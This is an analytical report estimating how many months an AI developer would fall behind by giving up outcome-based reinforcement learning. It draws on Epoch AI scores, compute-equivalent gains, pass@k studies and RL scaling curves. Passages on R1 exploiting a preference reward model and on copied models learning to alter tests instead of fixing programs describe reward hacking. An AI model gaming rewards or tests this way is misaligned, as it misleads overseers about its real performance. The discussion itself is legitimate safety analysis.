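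Imitation can also damage skills that the demonstrations don't cover. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained two models on 40,000 mathematics solutions by a larger Qwen model. One, Google's Gemma 3, got worse in all areas outside mathematics. The other, a Qwen model whose style was closer to the teacher's, also got worse in many areas but improved at some knowledge and planning tasks, and on GPQA Diamond it beat the versions trained by reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning also caused some forgetting, but in fewer areas.

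The demonstrations in that experiment had been filtered for correctness. This is common practice, but it complicates a promise to train only by imitation. If a developer generates many solutions and trains only on those that reach the right answer, it is selecting by outcome, and the model learns indirectly from results. A developer making the promise would have to specify whether such filtering is allowed.

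### Pairs of models on the ECI scale

Epoch AI's October 2025 table contains several pairs in which one company released both an ordinary model and a reasoning model:

| Ordinary model | ECI | Reasoning model | ECI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (November 2024) | 129.09 | o1 | 140.56 | 11.47 |
| GPT-4.1 | 136.19 | o3 | 144.16 | 7.97 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) | 132.34 | DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025) | 139.63 | 7.29 |
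| DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) | 132.34 | DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | 137.97 | 5.63 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (March 2025) | 136.16 | DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025) | 139.63 | 3.47 |

In the three DeepSeek rows, the gap between V3 and R1 depends heavily on which versions are compared. V3 gained almost 4 points between December and March, halving its gap to the May version of R1, with no increase in Epoch AI's estimate of its training compute.

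None of these pairs isolates the effect of outcome-based reinforcement learning. The ordinary model may have benefited from it too, which would make the measured difference too small. V3 certainly did, because DeepSeek had partly distilled it from an earlier reasoning model, according to Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*. The reasoning model may also have benefited from other improvements, which would make the difference too large. For example, DeepSeek had five more months to work on the May version of R1 than on the first V3.

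Some of the reasoning models' lead also comes from thinking longer before they answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scores 137.97 without thinking and 142.39 with it, a gain of 4.4 points with the same weights. The gain is 3.9 points for Claude Sonnet 4, 3.0 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 2.1 for Claude Opus 4.1.

Subtracting about 4 points from each difference and crediting reinforcement learning with the rest would understate what a developer loses by giving up the method, because extra working mainly helps models that have learned to use it. When DeepSeek had GPT-4o answer each AIME question 64 times and took the most common answer, the score rose only from 9.3% to 13.4%. Separate attempts can't build on each other as one long piece of working can, so the comparison is inexact, but it suggests that an ordinary model can't reach a reasoning model's score just by writing more. A developer that is allowed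 to copy a reasoning model loses less, because its student model copies the long working as well.

GPT-4.5 shows what a company gets if it spends heavily on pretraining instead of outcome-based reinforcement learning. OpenAI released it in February 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that it took ten times as much compute as GPT-4. On the raw capability scale that Ho and colleagues used, GPT-4.5 scored 2.09, below the 2.28 of the earlier o1 and the 2.65 of GPT-5, which came out that August. These gaps equal about 5 and 13 ECI points. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* explains that GPT-5 used roughly a third of GPT-4.5's compute because OpenAI had concentrated on the later stages of training with a smaller model. Some of the 13-point gap must come from half a year of other improvements, but GPT-4.5 is still probably the best available example of a frontier company's model without heavy outcome-based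 training.

### The gain as a multiple of compute

Anson Ho and Arden Berg, who wrote Epoch AI's analysis of reasoning models in August 2025, expressed the same gain in another unit. The compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which a developer would have to multiply an ordinary model's training compute for it to match the reasoning model. They estimated it in four steps:

1. Plot the benchmark scores of OpenAI's ordinary GPT models against their training compute, and fit a sigmoid curve.
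2. Take a reasoning model's score on the same benchmark.
3. Read off the curve how much compute an ordinary model would need for that score.
4. Divide by the compute of the reasoning model's ordinary counterpart.

GPT-4o would have needed about 9 times as much training compute to match o1 on GPQA Diamond. Across three science and mathematics benchmarks and two companies, estimates of this multiple range from 1 to 100, with a central value of about 10. The reasoning models probably took less than 20% more training compute than their non-reasoning counterparts. A developer that gave up reinforcement learning at that time would have freed at most a fifth of its training compute, but would have needed about ten times its total to make up for the loss.

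Ho and Berg also tried to separate the effect of reasoning training from that of longer working time, using Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without thinking. The two contributed about equally, and since the gains multiply, a tenfold total gain means roughly threefold from each. This split assumes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet is Claude 3.5 Sonnet with only reasoning training added, which Anthropic has not confirmed.

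The main bias probably makes the estimates too low. Later GPT models had better training methods as well as more compute, so the fitted curve overstates the effect of compute and understates how much would be needed to match o1. The ECI scores also suggest this. From GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, ten times the compute and two years of better methods together added 10.8 points in the October table, slightly less than o1's lead over GPT-4o.

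### Work with and without an answer key

Averaging over benchmarks hides large differences between kinds of work. The DeepSeek paper compares three models built on the same base. V3 had the usual refinement, R1-Zero learned only from rule-based rewards, and R1 learned from those rewards, demonstrations and human-style preferences.

| Test | V3 | R1-Zero | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (contest mathematics) | 39.2 | 77.9 | 79.8 |
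| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 59.1 | 75.8 | 71.5 |
| LiveCodeBench (contest programming) | 36.2 | 50.0 | 65.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real bugs) | 42.0 | 43.2 | 49.2 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 88.5 | 88.8 | 90.8 |
| IF-Eval (following instructions) | 86.1 | 46.6 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (preferred chat answers) | 70.0 | 24.7 | 87.6 |

Rewards for correct answers produced very large gains in contest mathematics and substantial gains in science and contest programming. They barely improved general knowledge, though MMLU scores were already too high to show much improvement. R1-Zero was also a poor assistant because it mixed English and Chinese, was hard to read and often ignored formatting instructions. DeepSeek fixed most of these problems in R1 with demonstrations and preference rewards, which a developer could still use if it gave up rewards for correct answers.

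However, preference rewards are a poor substitute for rewards based on checked answers. When DeepSeek trained R1 for too long with rewards from a model that predicted preferences, R1 learned to score well without giving better answers. DeepSeek therefore used these rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps. A rule that compares an answer with a key is much harder to exploit, so a developer can train against it for thousands of steps.

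Ho and Berg found that reasoning models did no better than ordinary ones on about 10% of the benchmarks they checked, and gained more than five percentage points on most of the others. Scores barely improved on GeoBench, which tests identifying where photographs were taken, and on a benchmark of creative fiction. OpenAI's testers saw little difference between o1-preview and GPT-4o in personal writing and editing.

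Reasoning models also did better on AidanBench, which asks for many original answers to open questions, so checkability doesn't fully explain their gains. But benchmarks need a way to score answers, so they contain more checkable work than ordinary jobs do. The ECI therefore probably overstates what a developer would lose without outcome-based reinforcement learning in fields such as writing or giving advice, but it may be roughly right for mathematics and code.

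### New abilities or more reliable ones

Researchers disagree about whether outcome-based reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or makes it use existing ones more reliably. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this by allowing models many attempts at each problem. Its measure, pass@k, counts a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts succeeds. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts.

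When given one attempt per problem, the models trained by reinforcement learning solved more problems than their base models. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models caught up and then overtook them. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems within 128 attempts than its trained version did. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this. The team read the base model's solutions to 25 very hard school problems that it had answered correctly at least once, and found sound reasoning for 24 of them.

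Such a reversal is easy to produce. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 5% of the time, and after training it solves the first 90% of the time and never solves the second. Its average score with one attempt per problem rises from 5% to 45%. But with 128 attempts per problem, the base model will almost certainly solve both, while the trained model will solve only the first.

Yue and colleagues conclude that current reinforcement learning yields nothing that the base model couldn't already produce, whereas distillation can add new ways of reasoning. Several replies dispute the claim about reinforcement learning. According to Cheng and colleagues, one team found that much longer training did widen the range of solvable problems, and another found that the comparison with the base model can change if solutions must have correct reasoning as well as a correct answer. *Curriculum Reinforcement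 Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) makes a similar case for training with a curriculum.

Cheng and colleagues' own experiments had mixed results. Most commonly, as Yue and colleagues had found, the trained model solved more problems on the first attempt but fewer within 1,024 attempts. On BoxNet, a task the base model rarely solved, a Qwen model improved on both measures, from 3.8% to 9.9% on the first attempt and from 34% to 51% within 1,024. Adding 5,000 programming problems to the training set reversed the direction of the change on a set of contest programming problems.

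The team also compared the strategies in the solutions and found that the model used fewer per question after training, 2.66 on average instead of 3.24. Yet about 13% of its solutions followed a strategy that none of the base model's 16 attempts at the question had used. These strategies may not be new to the model, because a strategy that the base model uses 5% of the time would be missing from 16 attempts 44% of the time. The team also shows mathematically that changing how often a model uses its existing strategies can either widen or narrow the range of problems it solves.

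Chess shows the effects of reinforcement learning in more detail, because a program can calculate the probability a model gives every legal move. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, trained small language models on human games, then on written-out lines of play, and finally by reinforcement learning on puzzles. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly raised the probability of correct moves that the model already rated highly. On hard puzzles, it sometimes moved a correct move from a probability below 5% into the model's top three, but it also made wrong moves more probable.

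A probability below 5% isn't zero, so even the chess results fit the view that reinforcement learning turns rare successes into regular ones. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) sets out this view but warns that success over many attempts is an imperfect measure of what a base model can do. In practice, making a very rare ability reliable differs little from adding a new one, because a model that succeeds at a task once in a million attempts is of little use for that task without further training.

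A developer that gives up the method loses capability on either view, because users normally want one good answer and benchmarks usually score one attempt. The exception is work where the user can easily check results. A programmer with a good set of tests could ask a model without this training for 128 programs and keep one that passes, at 128 times the cost. The dispute matters more for the future. If reinforcement learning can only draw on abilities the model gained in pretraining, its gains will run out unless base models improve, and a developer without it would at some point stop falling further behind.

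### More compute for reinforcement learning

The pairs in Epoch AI's table date from when companies used little compute for reinforcement learning. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that R1-Zero's reinforcement learning took 100,000 GPU-hours, or 3.75% of the compute used for pretraining. OpenAI then used more than ten times as much compute on reinforcement learning for o3 as for o1, and xAI made a similar increase from Grok 3 to Grok 4. o3 scores 3.6 points higher than o1 on the ECI, though Ho and Berg think o3 may also have had a better base model.

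Khatri and colleagues found that scores during training follow a curve with a ceiling:

score = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

Here C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning so far, R₀ the score at the start, A the ceiling, C_mid the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B the steepness of the curve. Suppose a model starts at 20% with a ceiling of 60%, C_mid is 10,000 GPU-hours and B is 1. It reaches 40% after 10,000 GPU-hours, 56% after 100,000 and 59.6% after a million, so the second tenfold increase in compute adds less than 4 percentage points, compared with about 16 for the first.

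This curve, fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run with an 8-billion-parameter model, closely predicted the next 50,000. But the ceiling applies only to one model and one training recipe. More precise arithmetic in the last layer raised it from 52% to 61%, and larger models had higher ceilings.

Reinforcement learning at the frontier may still be some way from its performance ceiling. In Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), scores on the training tasks rise linearly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each doubling of the steps adds the same amount. This holds whether the model is scored on one attempt or on the best of 16, and accuracy also kept rising on tasks the model had not trained on. Cheng and colleagues extended two runs to nearly twice the original compute. The run on mathematics alone stayed close to a straight line, while the run on mathematics and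 code flattened. Predictions were good for mathematics but unreliable for coding and planning.

Reinforcement learning also works better on a stronger base model. In the chess experiments, a model's pretraining loss predicted its score after reinforcement learning very well, and models pretrained on more games improved faster per unit of compute. Shen and colleagues found the same pattern in a billion-parameter language model trained on mathematics. They then calculated the best way to divide a fixed budget between pretraining and reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning's share rose with the budget, from about 20% for a 50-million-parameter model to 28% for one with 680 million.

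This suggests that a developer loses more by giving up the method as budgets grow. It is only weak evidence of how much more, because the calculation stops at 10²¹ operations and GPT-5 took tens of thousands of times as many. But it agrees with what the companies have done. The differences of about 3 to 11 points between models from 2024 and 2025 therefore probably understate what a frontier developer would lose in late 2026, at least in work with checkable results.

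### Long tasks on a computer

The evidence is weakest for long agent tasks, in which a model works through many steps with software tools. R1 beat V3 by only 7 points on SWE-bench Verified, but this barely tested the method, because DeepSeek had done little reinforcement learning on software engineering. It had done little because checking whether a code fix works takes much longer than comparing a number with an answer key.

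Developers have since invested heavily in this kind of training. Meta says that for Muse Spark 1.2, released in August 2026, it greatly increased the training compute for coding tasks and used more varied training environments. It also trained the model together with Muse Code, the program the model uses to edit and run software. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Muse Code and Muse Spark 1.2*, takes the release as more evidence that skill in long sequences of tool use is now a model's most important characteristic. No developer has published a comparison on such tasks between matched models trained with and without outcome-based reinforcement learning.

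There is reason to expect a large effect even if reinforcement learning only makes models more reliable. If a task has 100 steps and any mistake causes failure, a model that gets each step right 95% of the time completes the task in less than 1% of attempts. At 99% per step, it completes the task in 37% of attempts. Real agents can notice and correct some of their mistakes, which reduces the effect, but R1-Zero also learned to correct mistakes through training on outcome rewards.

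However, a reward that arrives only at the end of a long task gives little guidance about which step went wrong. The chess models got better at proposing good moves but still struggled with lines of more than five moves. Demonstrations could help if someone can supply enough of them. People rarely record every command, error message and false start of a week's work, so most long demonstrations would have to come from other models. The best of those models learned through outcome-based reinforcement learning.

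## Estimating the months lost by giving up outcome-based reinforcement learning

A frontier company that had given up outcome-based reinforcement learning in 2024 would probably be one to two years behind by December 2026, unless it copied other companies' reasoning models. Nobody seems to have published an estimate of this lag in months. The figures here are original calculations, based mostly on Epoch AI's scores and trends, and assume that the company still matched its rivals in money, chips and staff.

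### The loss in early 2025

The simplest estimate is the score gap between an ordinary model and a reasoning model from the same company, divided by the pace of the frontier. In Epoch AI's October 2025 table, o1 is 11.5 ECI points above GPT-4o. At 14 points a year, that gap equals 9.8 months of frontier progress. The table below repeats the calculation for other pairs. Its last column ignores the reasoning model and counts back to the day a released model first reached the ordinary model's score.

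| Ordinary model | Reasoning model | Months, by division | Months, by look-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (November 2024) | o1 | 9.8 | 5.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | o3 | 6.8 | 7.0 |
| GPT-4.5 | o1 | 3.5 | 5.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) | DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025) | 6.2 | 3.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (March 2025) | DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025) | 3.0 | 6.3 |

The pace of 14 points a year comes from a later fit of the index, but this has little effect on the estimate. In the October table, the frontier rose from 136.75 with o1-mini to 150 with GPT-5 in 329 days, or 14.7 points a year.

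The two methods agree on about seven months for GPT-4.1. They disagree for GPT-4o because Claude 3.5 Sonnet, also an ordinary model, had passed GPT-4o's score in June 2024. The look-up method stops at that date, so it leaves out the large jump o1 made in December, which the division method counts in full.

The other four look-ups depend on o1-mini, a small reasoning model that OpenAI released on 12 September 2024. At high effort, o1-mini scores 136.75, just above GPT-4.5 at 136.42 and GPT-4.1 at 136.19. At medium effort, it scores 135.31, which is 1.44 points lower and below both models. Using the medium score would mean counting from o1 instead, which would shorten the lags by about three months, to 2.4 months for GPT-4.5 and 3.9 for GPT-4.1.

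Training compute offers a check that doesn't use these pairs' ECI scores. Ho and Berg estimated for Epoch AI that early reasoning models gained as much as they would have from about ten times the training compute. Converting that gain into ECI points requires knowing how much extra compute raises capability. Ho and colleagues measured this within three generations of Llama models, since the models in each generation shared a recipe and differed mainly in compute. On average, capability rose by 0.168 raw units each time compute grew by a factor of e, about 2.7. A tenfold increase is 2.3 such steps, so it adds 0.39 raw units. That equals 9.2 ECI points, or about eight months.

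The slopes for the three generations ranged from 0.12 to 0.20, so the loss could be anywhere from six to nine months even if the factor of ten were exact. That factor is very uncertain, because Ho and Berg's estimates of it ranged from 1 to 100, which corresponds to a loss of between zero and 16 months.

A fair estimate for early 2025 is that giving up outcome-based reinforcement learning would have put a developer six to ten months behind the frontier. Open-weight models, whose developers had kept using the method, usually trailed by less.

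### How the lag grows

A developer that falls behind once and then keeps pace has a constant lag. If reinforcement learning also makes the frontier advance faster than a developer without it, the lag grows every year.

Suppose two developers are level on the day the frontier speeds up. From then on the frontier gains g_F points a year and the imitative developer gains g_I. After t years the imitative developer has gained g_I × t points. The frontier gained that many in its first g_I × t / g_F years, and the rest of the t years is the lag. Each year therefore adds:

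12 × (1 − g_I / g_F) months

If the imitative developer progresses at half the frontier's pace, it loses six months a year. If it stands still, it loses all twelve.

As a first guess, the imitative developer might continue at the frontier's pace from before the 2024 acceleration. Ho and colleagues estimate that pace at 0.352 raw units a year and the frontier's pace since then at 0.689, so the lag would grow by 5.9 months a year. By December 2026 it would reach 16 months if counted from April 2024, the breakpoint in their fit, or 13 months if counted from September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models.

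Epoch AI's separate trends for reasoning and non-reasoning models give a longer lag. Reasoning models at the frontier have gained 14 points a year and non-reasoning models 6, so the lag grows by 6.9 months a year. The reasoning trend also began almost 5 points higher, which adds the 4.2 months the frontier takes to gain those points. The total lag reaches 19 to 20 months by December 2026.

On these assumptions, the imitative developer's best model would now score about 146. In Epoch AI's September 2026 figures, that is between Gemini 2.5 Pro (March 2025, 144.63) and o3 (April 2025, 147.06).

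The developer would need much more than 20 months to reach today's frontier. The record in November was 174, some 28 points higher, which would take almost five years at 6 points a year. The look-up lag also leaves out the acceleration of 2026, because it depends only on when the frontier passed 146, which was in spring 2025.

The October table allows a partial test of this calculation. Its best ordinary model, which answers without long reasoning, is Qwen3-Max-Instruct, released by Alibaba in September 2025. The calculation predicts that an imitative model would lag by 11 months at that date. Qwen3-Max-Instruct scores 140.68, while o1 scores 140.74 at medium effort and 140.56 at high effort. The Alibaba model's lag is therefore shorter than predicted, at 9.2 months counting from o1's medium score or 6.0 months counting from the next record, Gemini 2.5 Pro. The calculation probably overstates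 the lag, and Alibaba's model probably also gained something from reinforcement learning or from copying reasoning models.

Another reason to doubt the assumed 6 points a year is that after 2024 the leading companies put their best efforts into reasoning models, and many of their ordinary models were cheaper side products. A company that sold only ordinary models would have put more effort into them. From Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 to Qwen3-Max-Instruct, the best ordinary score in the October table rose by 8.5 points a year. Using 8.5 instead of 6 shortens the lag in December 2026 to about 15 months.

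### Whether reinforcement learning caused the acceleration

The calculation attributes all of the acceleration in 2024 to outcome-based reinforcement learning, and the estimated lag is proportional to the share attributed. If reinforcement learning caused only half of the initial jump and half of the increase in slope, the estimate falls from 19–20 months to about ten.

The April 2024 breakpoint may not count against the method, even though it came five months before o1-preview. Ho and colleagues fitted two lines that have to meet, so their fit can't show a sudden jump. If scores jump in September and then climb more steeply, the fit has to begin the steep line earlier. Epoch AI's two separate trends, extended backwards, cross in about February 2024, so one might expect an April breakpoint from a change that began in September. Developers may also have used outcome rewards before they sold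 reasoning models. Some observers suspected this in mid-2024 because Claude 3.5 Sonnet was so strong at software.

Later records point more clearly to the method. Ho and colleagues note that, in data through late 2025, every model that raised the frontier after October 2024 was a reasoning model. nostalgebraist suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic sped up at different times because large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning reached Anthropic later. The popular explanation for Anthropic's acceleration is that coding agents now help to build the models, but nobody proposed that for OpenAI in 2024, when agents weren't good enough.

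The strongest evidence comes from models with almost the same pretraining loss, which Kaplan compared in December 2026. Because loss measures a model before any reinforcement learning, differences between such models must come mainly from later training or from longer working. A Japanese news report, oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), lists the scores on Anthropic's own capability index:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index |
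|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 was clearly the best of the four at predicting text, but it scored 12 points below o3. Three Claude models, which Kaplan calls 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, also had similar losses and scored 130, 133 and 140. Their scores rose ten points in eight months, or 15 points a year, and hardly any of that gain came from pretraining.

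On Anthropic's index, the gap between GPT-4o and o1 is 15.5 points, four more than on the ECI. If that index rises about as fast as the ECI, the snapshot estimate for the pair grows from about ten months to 13.

These comparisons still don't isolate outcome rewards, because later training also includes demonstrations and human preferences, both of which a developer could keep. Thinking adds 3 ECI points to Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score, so perhaps three of the ten points the Claude models gained came from longer reasoning. Epoch AI warns that heavier reinforcement learning, more computing power during use and long written reasoning all arrived within a few months of each other.

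It is uncertain how much of that bundle an imitative developer would lose. Ho and Berg attributed about half of the tenfold compute gain to training and half to longer working. If people could teach a model to use longer working by writing good demonstrations, the developer would lose only the training half, a factor of about three in compute, or 4.6 ECI points. The snapshot estimate would then fall from eight months to four. However, GPT-4o gained little from repeated attempts at the AIME, so a model probably has to learn to use extra working before benefiting much from it.

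### Better pretraining in 2026

An imitative developer keeps all the gains from pretraining, and pretraining has recently improved a great deal. Mowshowitz reads OpenAI's loss figures as evidence that the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the move to reasoning. Pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3. The estimate of 6 points a year therefore comes from an unusually bad period for pretraining, at least at OpenAI.

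Pachocki also gives a more general reason to expect a small loss. He argues that other AI methods mostly "harness" intelligence that comes from learning to predict a very large body of data. If so, a developer without reinforcement learning would still have most of the intelligence. But users benefit only from intelligence that a model applies, and the difference between GPT-4o and o3 suggests that harnessing it can add 22 points.

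The lag in December depends on how fast an imitative developer would have progressed since February 2026, when OpenAI's loss began to fall quickly. By the earlier calculation, the developer was 14 months behind at that point. If its pace then rose to 14 points a year, the lag would have stopped growing and would still be 14 months in December. If its pace rose to 22 points a year, about the frontier's pace since April, the lag would have shrunk to eight months.

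Eight months looks too optimistic. In small experiments, reinforcement learning worked better on models with stronger pretraining, so companies that use it should gain more from improvements in pretraining. According to Techkoll, METR's researchers suspect that models also differ in how well they use additional output, and an imitative developer would have trouble improving that skill.

The loss figures aren't enough to estimate the months lost. From GPT-4o to GPT-4.5, loss fell by 0.028 and Anthropic's index rose by ten points. If that ratio still held, the recent fall of 0.156 a year reported by Cotra, Denain and Cunningham would raise the score of a model without reasoning training by 56 points a year. The frontier has risen far more slowly than that, so the ratio must have changed, and no developer has released a model without reasoning training that we could use to measure the new ratio.

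### Giving up checked outcomes, or all reinforcement learning

Version (b) of the commitment allows training on human preferences but not on checked outcomes. It most closely matches the ordinary models in the calculation, so its estimate starts from a lag of 14 to 20 months, depending on how much the developer gained from better pretraining in 2026.

Giving up outcome-based reinforcement learning would also free compute for pretraining. In 2024 and 2025 reasoning training took less than a fifth of training compute, but its share has since grown. If rivals now spend half their training compute on reinforcement learning, a developer that moved that half into pretraining would double its pretraining compute. By the Llama slopes, doubling adds 2.8 ECI points, or 2.4 months of progress. This lowers the estimate for (b) to about 12 to 17 months.

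The estimate could change further depending on what human raters are allowed to check. A developer that let them check every step of a proof would lose fewer months, but it would have abandoned most of its commitment to give up outcome-based reinforcement learning.

Version (a) forbids all reinforcement learning and excludes text written by reasoning models from the training data. It must put the developer further behind than (b) does, because the ordinary models in the trend of 6 points a year were often trained with one or the other. DeepSeek-V3, for example, was partly distilled from an early reasoning model. Nobody knows how much of the trend these methods explain. If they explain half, the imitative developer gains only 3 points a year and is 25 months behind in December 2026. Allowing for better pretraining and spare compute as before gives a range of about 15 to 23 months.

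The simplest way to keep text by reasoning models out of the training data is to use nothing written after September 2024. The model would then have no information about the past two years except what it could look up, which is an additional problem that a capability index hardly measures. Filtering out text by reasoning models would allow the use of newer data, but the filter would miss some passages.

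Pachocki's proposed limits would put both versions at a disadvantage. He wants developers to agree on thresholds for pretraining loss and other measures, which none would cross until it can understand and monitor its models well enough. A developer that relies on pretraining would reach a limit on pretraining loss with a less capable model. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网, 2026) explains that such a limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

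### Copying other companies' reasoning models

Under version (c), where the developer may imitate rivals' reasoning models, the lag no longer depends on how fast imitation alone can progress. It has three parts:

lag at release = age of the copied model's capability + time to collect data and train + shortfall of the copy

DeepSeek's own copies give an idea of the shortfall. The Llama model that it trained on R1's outputs came out on the same day as R1 and scored 1.6 points lower, which is 1.4 months at the frontier's pace. (By look-up the copy was 4.3 months behind the frontier and R1 only 1.1, because o1-mini's score lies between theirs.)

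Suppose a developer starts copying the best released model on the day it comes out and needs three months to collect the data and train. With the same shortfall, it is 4.4 months behind when it releases the copy. Its lag then grows until it releases the next copy. If it releases a copy every four months, its average lag is 6.4 months.

The shortfall is probably larger now than it was for R1. Copying worked very well on short mathematics and science problems, but long agent tasks depend more on training the model on its own attempts. A shortfall of 5 points instead of 1.6 would add about three months.

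Access to the best models is a bigger problem. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published in November 2026, treats distillation as a safety issue and describes several layers of defence, including detecting coordinated campaigns. It stresses protecting the exact text of a model's reasoning, which imitators want most. A developer that respected such restrictions would need a rival's permission or have to copy an open-weight model, whose full reasoning anyone can read.

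On 3 December the best open-weight model was about three months behind the frontier. If copying it took another three months, and the copy had the smaller shortfall of 1.5 months, the copy would be 7.5 months behind when it was finished. Copying open-weight models is slower but much more secure, since nobody can withdraw weights that are already public. However, the developer still needs someone to keep publishing better models.

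Safety is one reason to prefer imitation, though copying may not preserve that advantage. According to 凤凰网, Kaplan thinks pushing development towards reinforcement learning may carry a greater risk of models departing from human intentions. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents, though oaoage reports that Kaplan calls this evidence preliminary and circumstantial.

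A developer under (c) runs no such environments, so its model is never rewarded for finding a flaw in one. This is a real advantage, because the training puts no pressure on the model to discover new ways to cheat. But the copied model was trained under that pressure, and it may have learned, for example, to alter the tests instead of repairing the program. If the copied model's transcripts include examples of this, the copy learns to do the same. The developer can delete the examples it notices, but the most worrying ones look like honest work. If the developer keeps only transcripts whose results pass a check, it also reintroduces selection by outcome.

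Copying therefore preserves part of the safety reason for giving up outcome-based reinforcement learning, and how much depends on how well the developer can inspect what it copies. It doesn't address the concern of a developer who worries about anyone training powerful models this way, because it relies on other companies continuing to do so. Versions (a) and (b) separate the developer more cleanly from this kind of training, but add perhaps another six to 15 months to its lag.

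### Mathematics, software and writing

All these estimates use a general index, and the loss would be very uneven across kinds of work.

The case for a large loss is strong in mathematics, where answers are easy to check. On the OTIS Mock AIME contest, Epoch AI found that ordinary models were progressing slowly while reasoning models scored far above them. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its longest thinking, the gain expressed as compute was four times as large on that contest as on GPQA Diamond. By the Llama slopes, a factor of four in compute is worth 5.5 ECI points, so a developer might lose nearly five months more in mathematics than on science questions. This conversion is rough because the slopes come from a general index. The commitment restricts only training, so the developer could recover some of the loss by letting its model attempt a proof many times and keeping one that a proof checker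 accepts, though each additional attempt costs money.

Time horizons, the length of software task a model completes half the time, give a separate estimate. In 2024 their doubling time at the frontier fell from about seven months to four. If an imitative developer had stayed at seven, it would have progressed at four-sevenths of the frontier's pace, and its lag would grow by 5.1 months a year. From April 2024 to December 2026 the lag would grow by almost 14 months, or 3.4 doublings at the frontier's rate. The developer's time horizon would then be about a tenth of the frontier's, or about four hours if the frontier's were 40.

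The loss could be larger still if coding agents speed up AI research, as many people think they now do at Anthropic. A developer with weaker agents would then improve its next model more slowly, unless it rented agents from its rivals. An estimate that assumes a fixed pace for the imitative developer leaves this effect out.

WeirdML provides the best argument that software would lose less. Epoch AI found no acceleration on this test, though the record is short, and if the frontier hasn't accelerated, the formula for a growing lag gives zero. But the test is more like a short, awkward programming problem than a week of work with an agent, so a developer might keep up reasonably well on short problems and fall far behind on long agentic work.

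The loss would probably be smallest in writing and general knowledge, where reasoning models gained little. GPT-4.5 had a reputation for good writing, so a company that put all its compute into pretraining might even lead in these areas for a while. But o1 and even the small o3-mini beat GPT-4.5 on AidanBench, which asks for original answers to open questions. A loss of zero to three months seems a reasonable guess for plain writing and recall. That guess would be too low for research reports and similar office work, where a model has to search, calculate and check its sources over many steps.

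The commercial cost therefore depends heavily on what the developer sells. The commitment might hardly affect a company that sells a writing assistant, but it would leave a company that sells coding agents with a product about a year behind the frontier.

### Assumptions and results

The rows for 2026 refer to December, and all but the one on long software tasks refer to general capability.

| Estimate | Main assumptions | Months behind | What moves it most |
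|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, by division | The paired models differ only in reasoning training; frontier gains 14 points a year | 6 to 10 | The choice of pair: the closest DeepSeek versions give 3 |
| Early 2025, by look-up | GPT-4.5 and GPT-4.1 stand for imitative models | 5.5 to 7 | o1-mini's effort setting: medium gives 2.4 to 3.9 |
| Early 2025, from compute | Reasoning training equals ten times the compute | 8 | The factor of ten: a range of 1 to 100 gives 0 to 16 |
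| 2026, old slope continued | Imitative developer keeps the frontier's pace from before 2024 | 13 to 16 | The share of the acceleration due to reinforcement learning: half the share halves the lag |
| 2026, separate trends | 6 points a year against 14, after a jump of 5 points | 19 to 20 | The imitative developer's pace: 8.5 points a year gives 15 |
| 2026, version (b) | Separate trends, adjusted for spare compute and better pretraining | 12 to 17 | How much better pretraining helps a model without reasoning training |
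| 2026, version (a) | As for (b), but 3 points a year until February 2026 or throughout | 15 to 23 | How much ordinary models owe to preference rewards and reasoning text |
| 2026, version (c), best released model | Three months to train; copy falls 1.6 points short | 4 to 5 at release | Access to the model's full reasoning |
| 2026, version (c), best open-weight model | As above, with a model three months behind | 7 to 8 at release | How far open-weight models trail |
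| 2026, long software tasks | Time horizons double every seven months instead of four | 14 | Whether the old doubling time would have continued |
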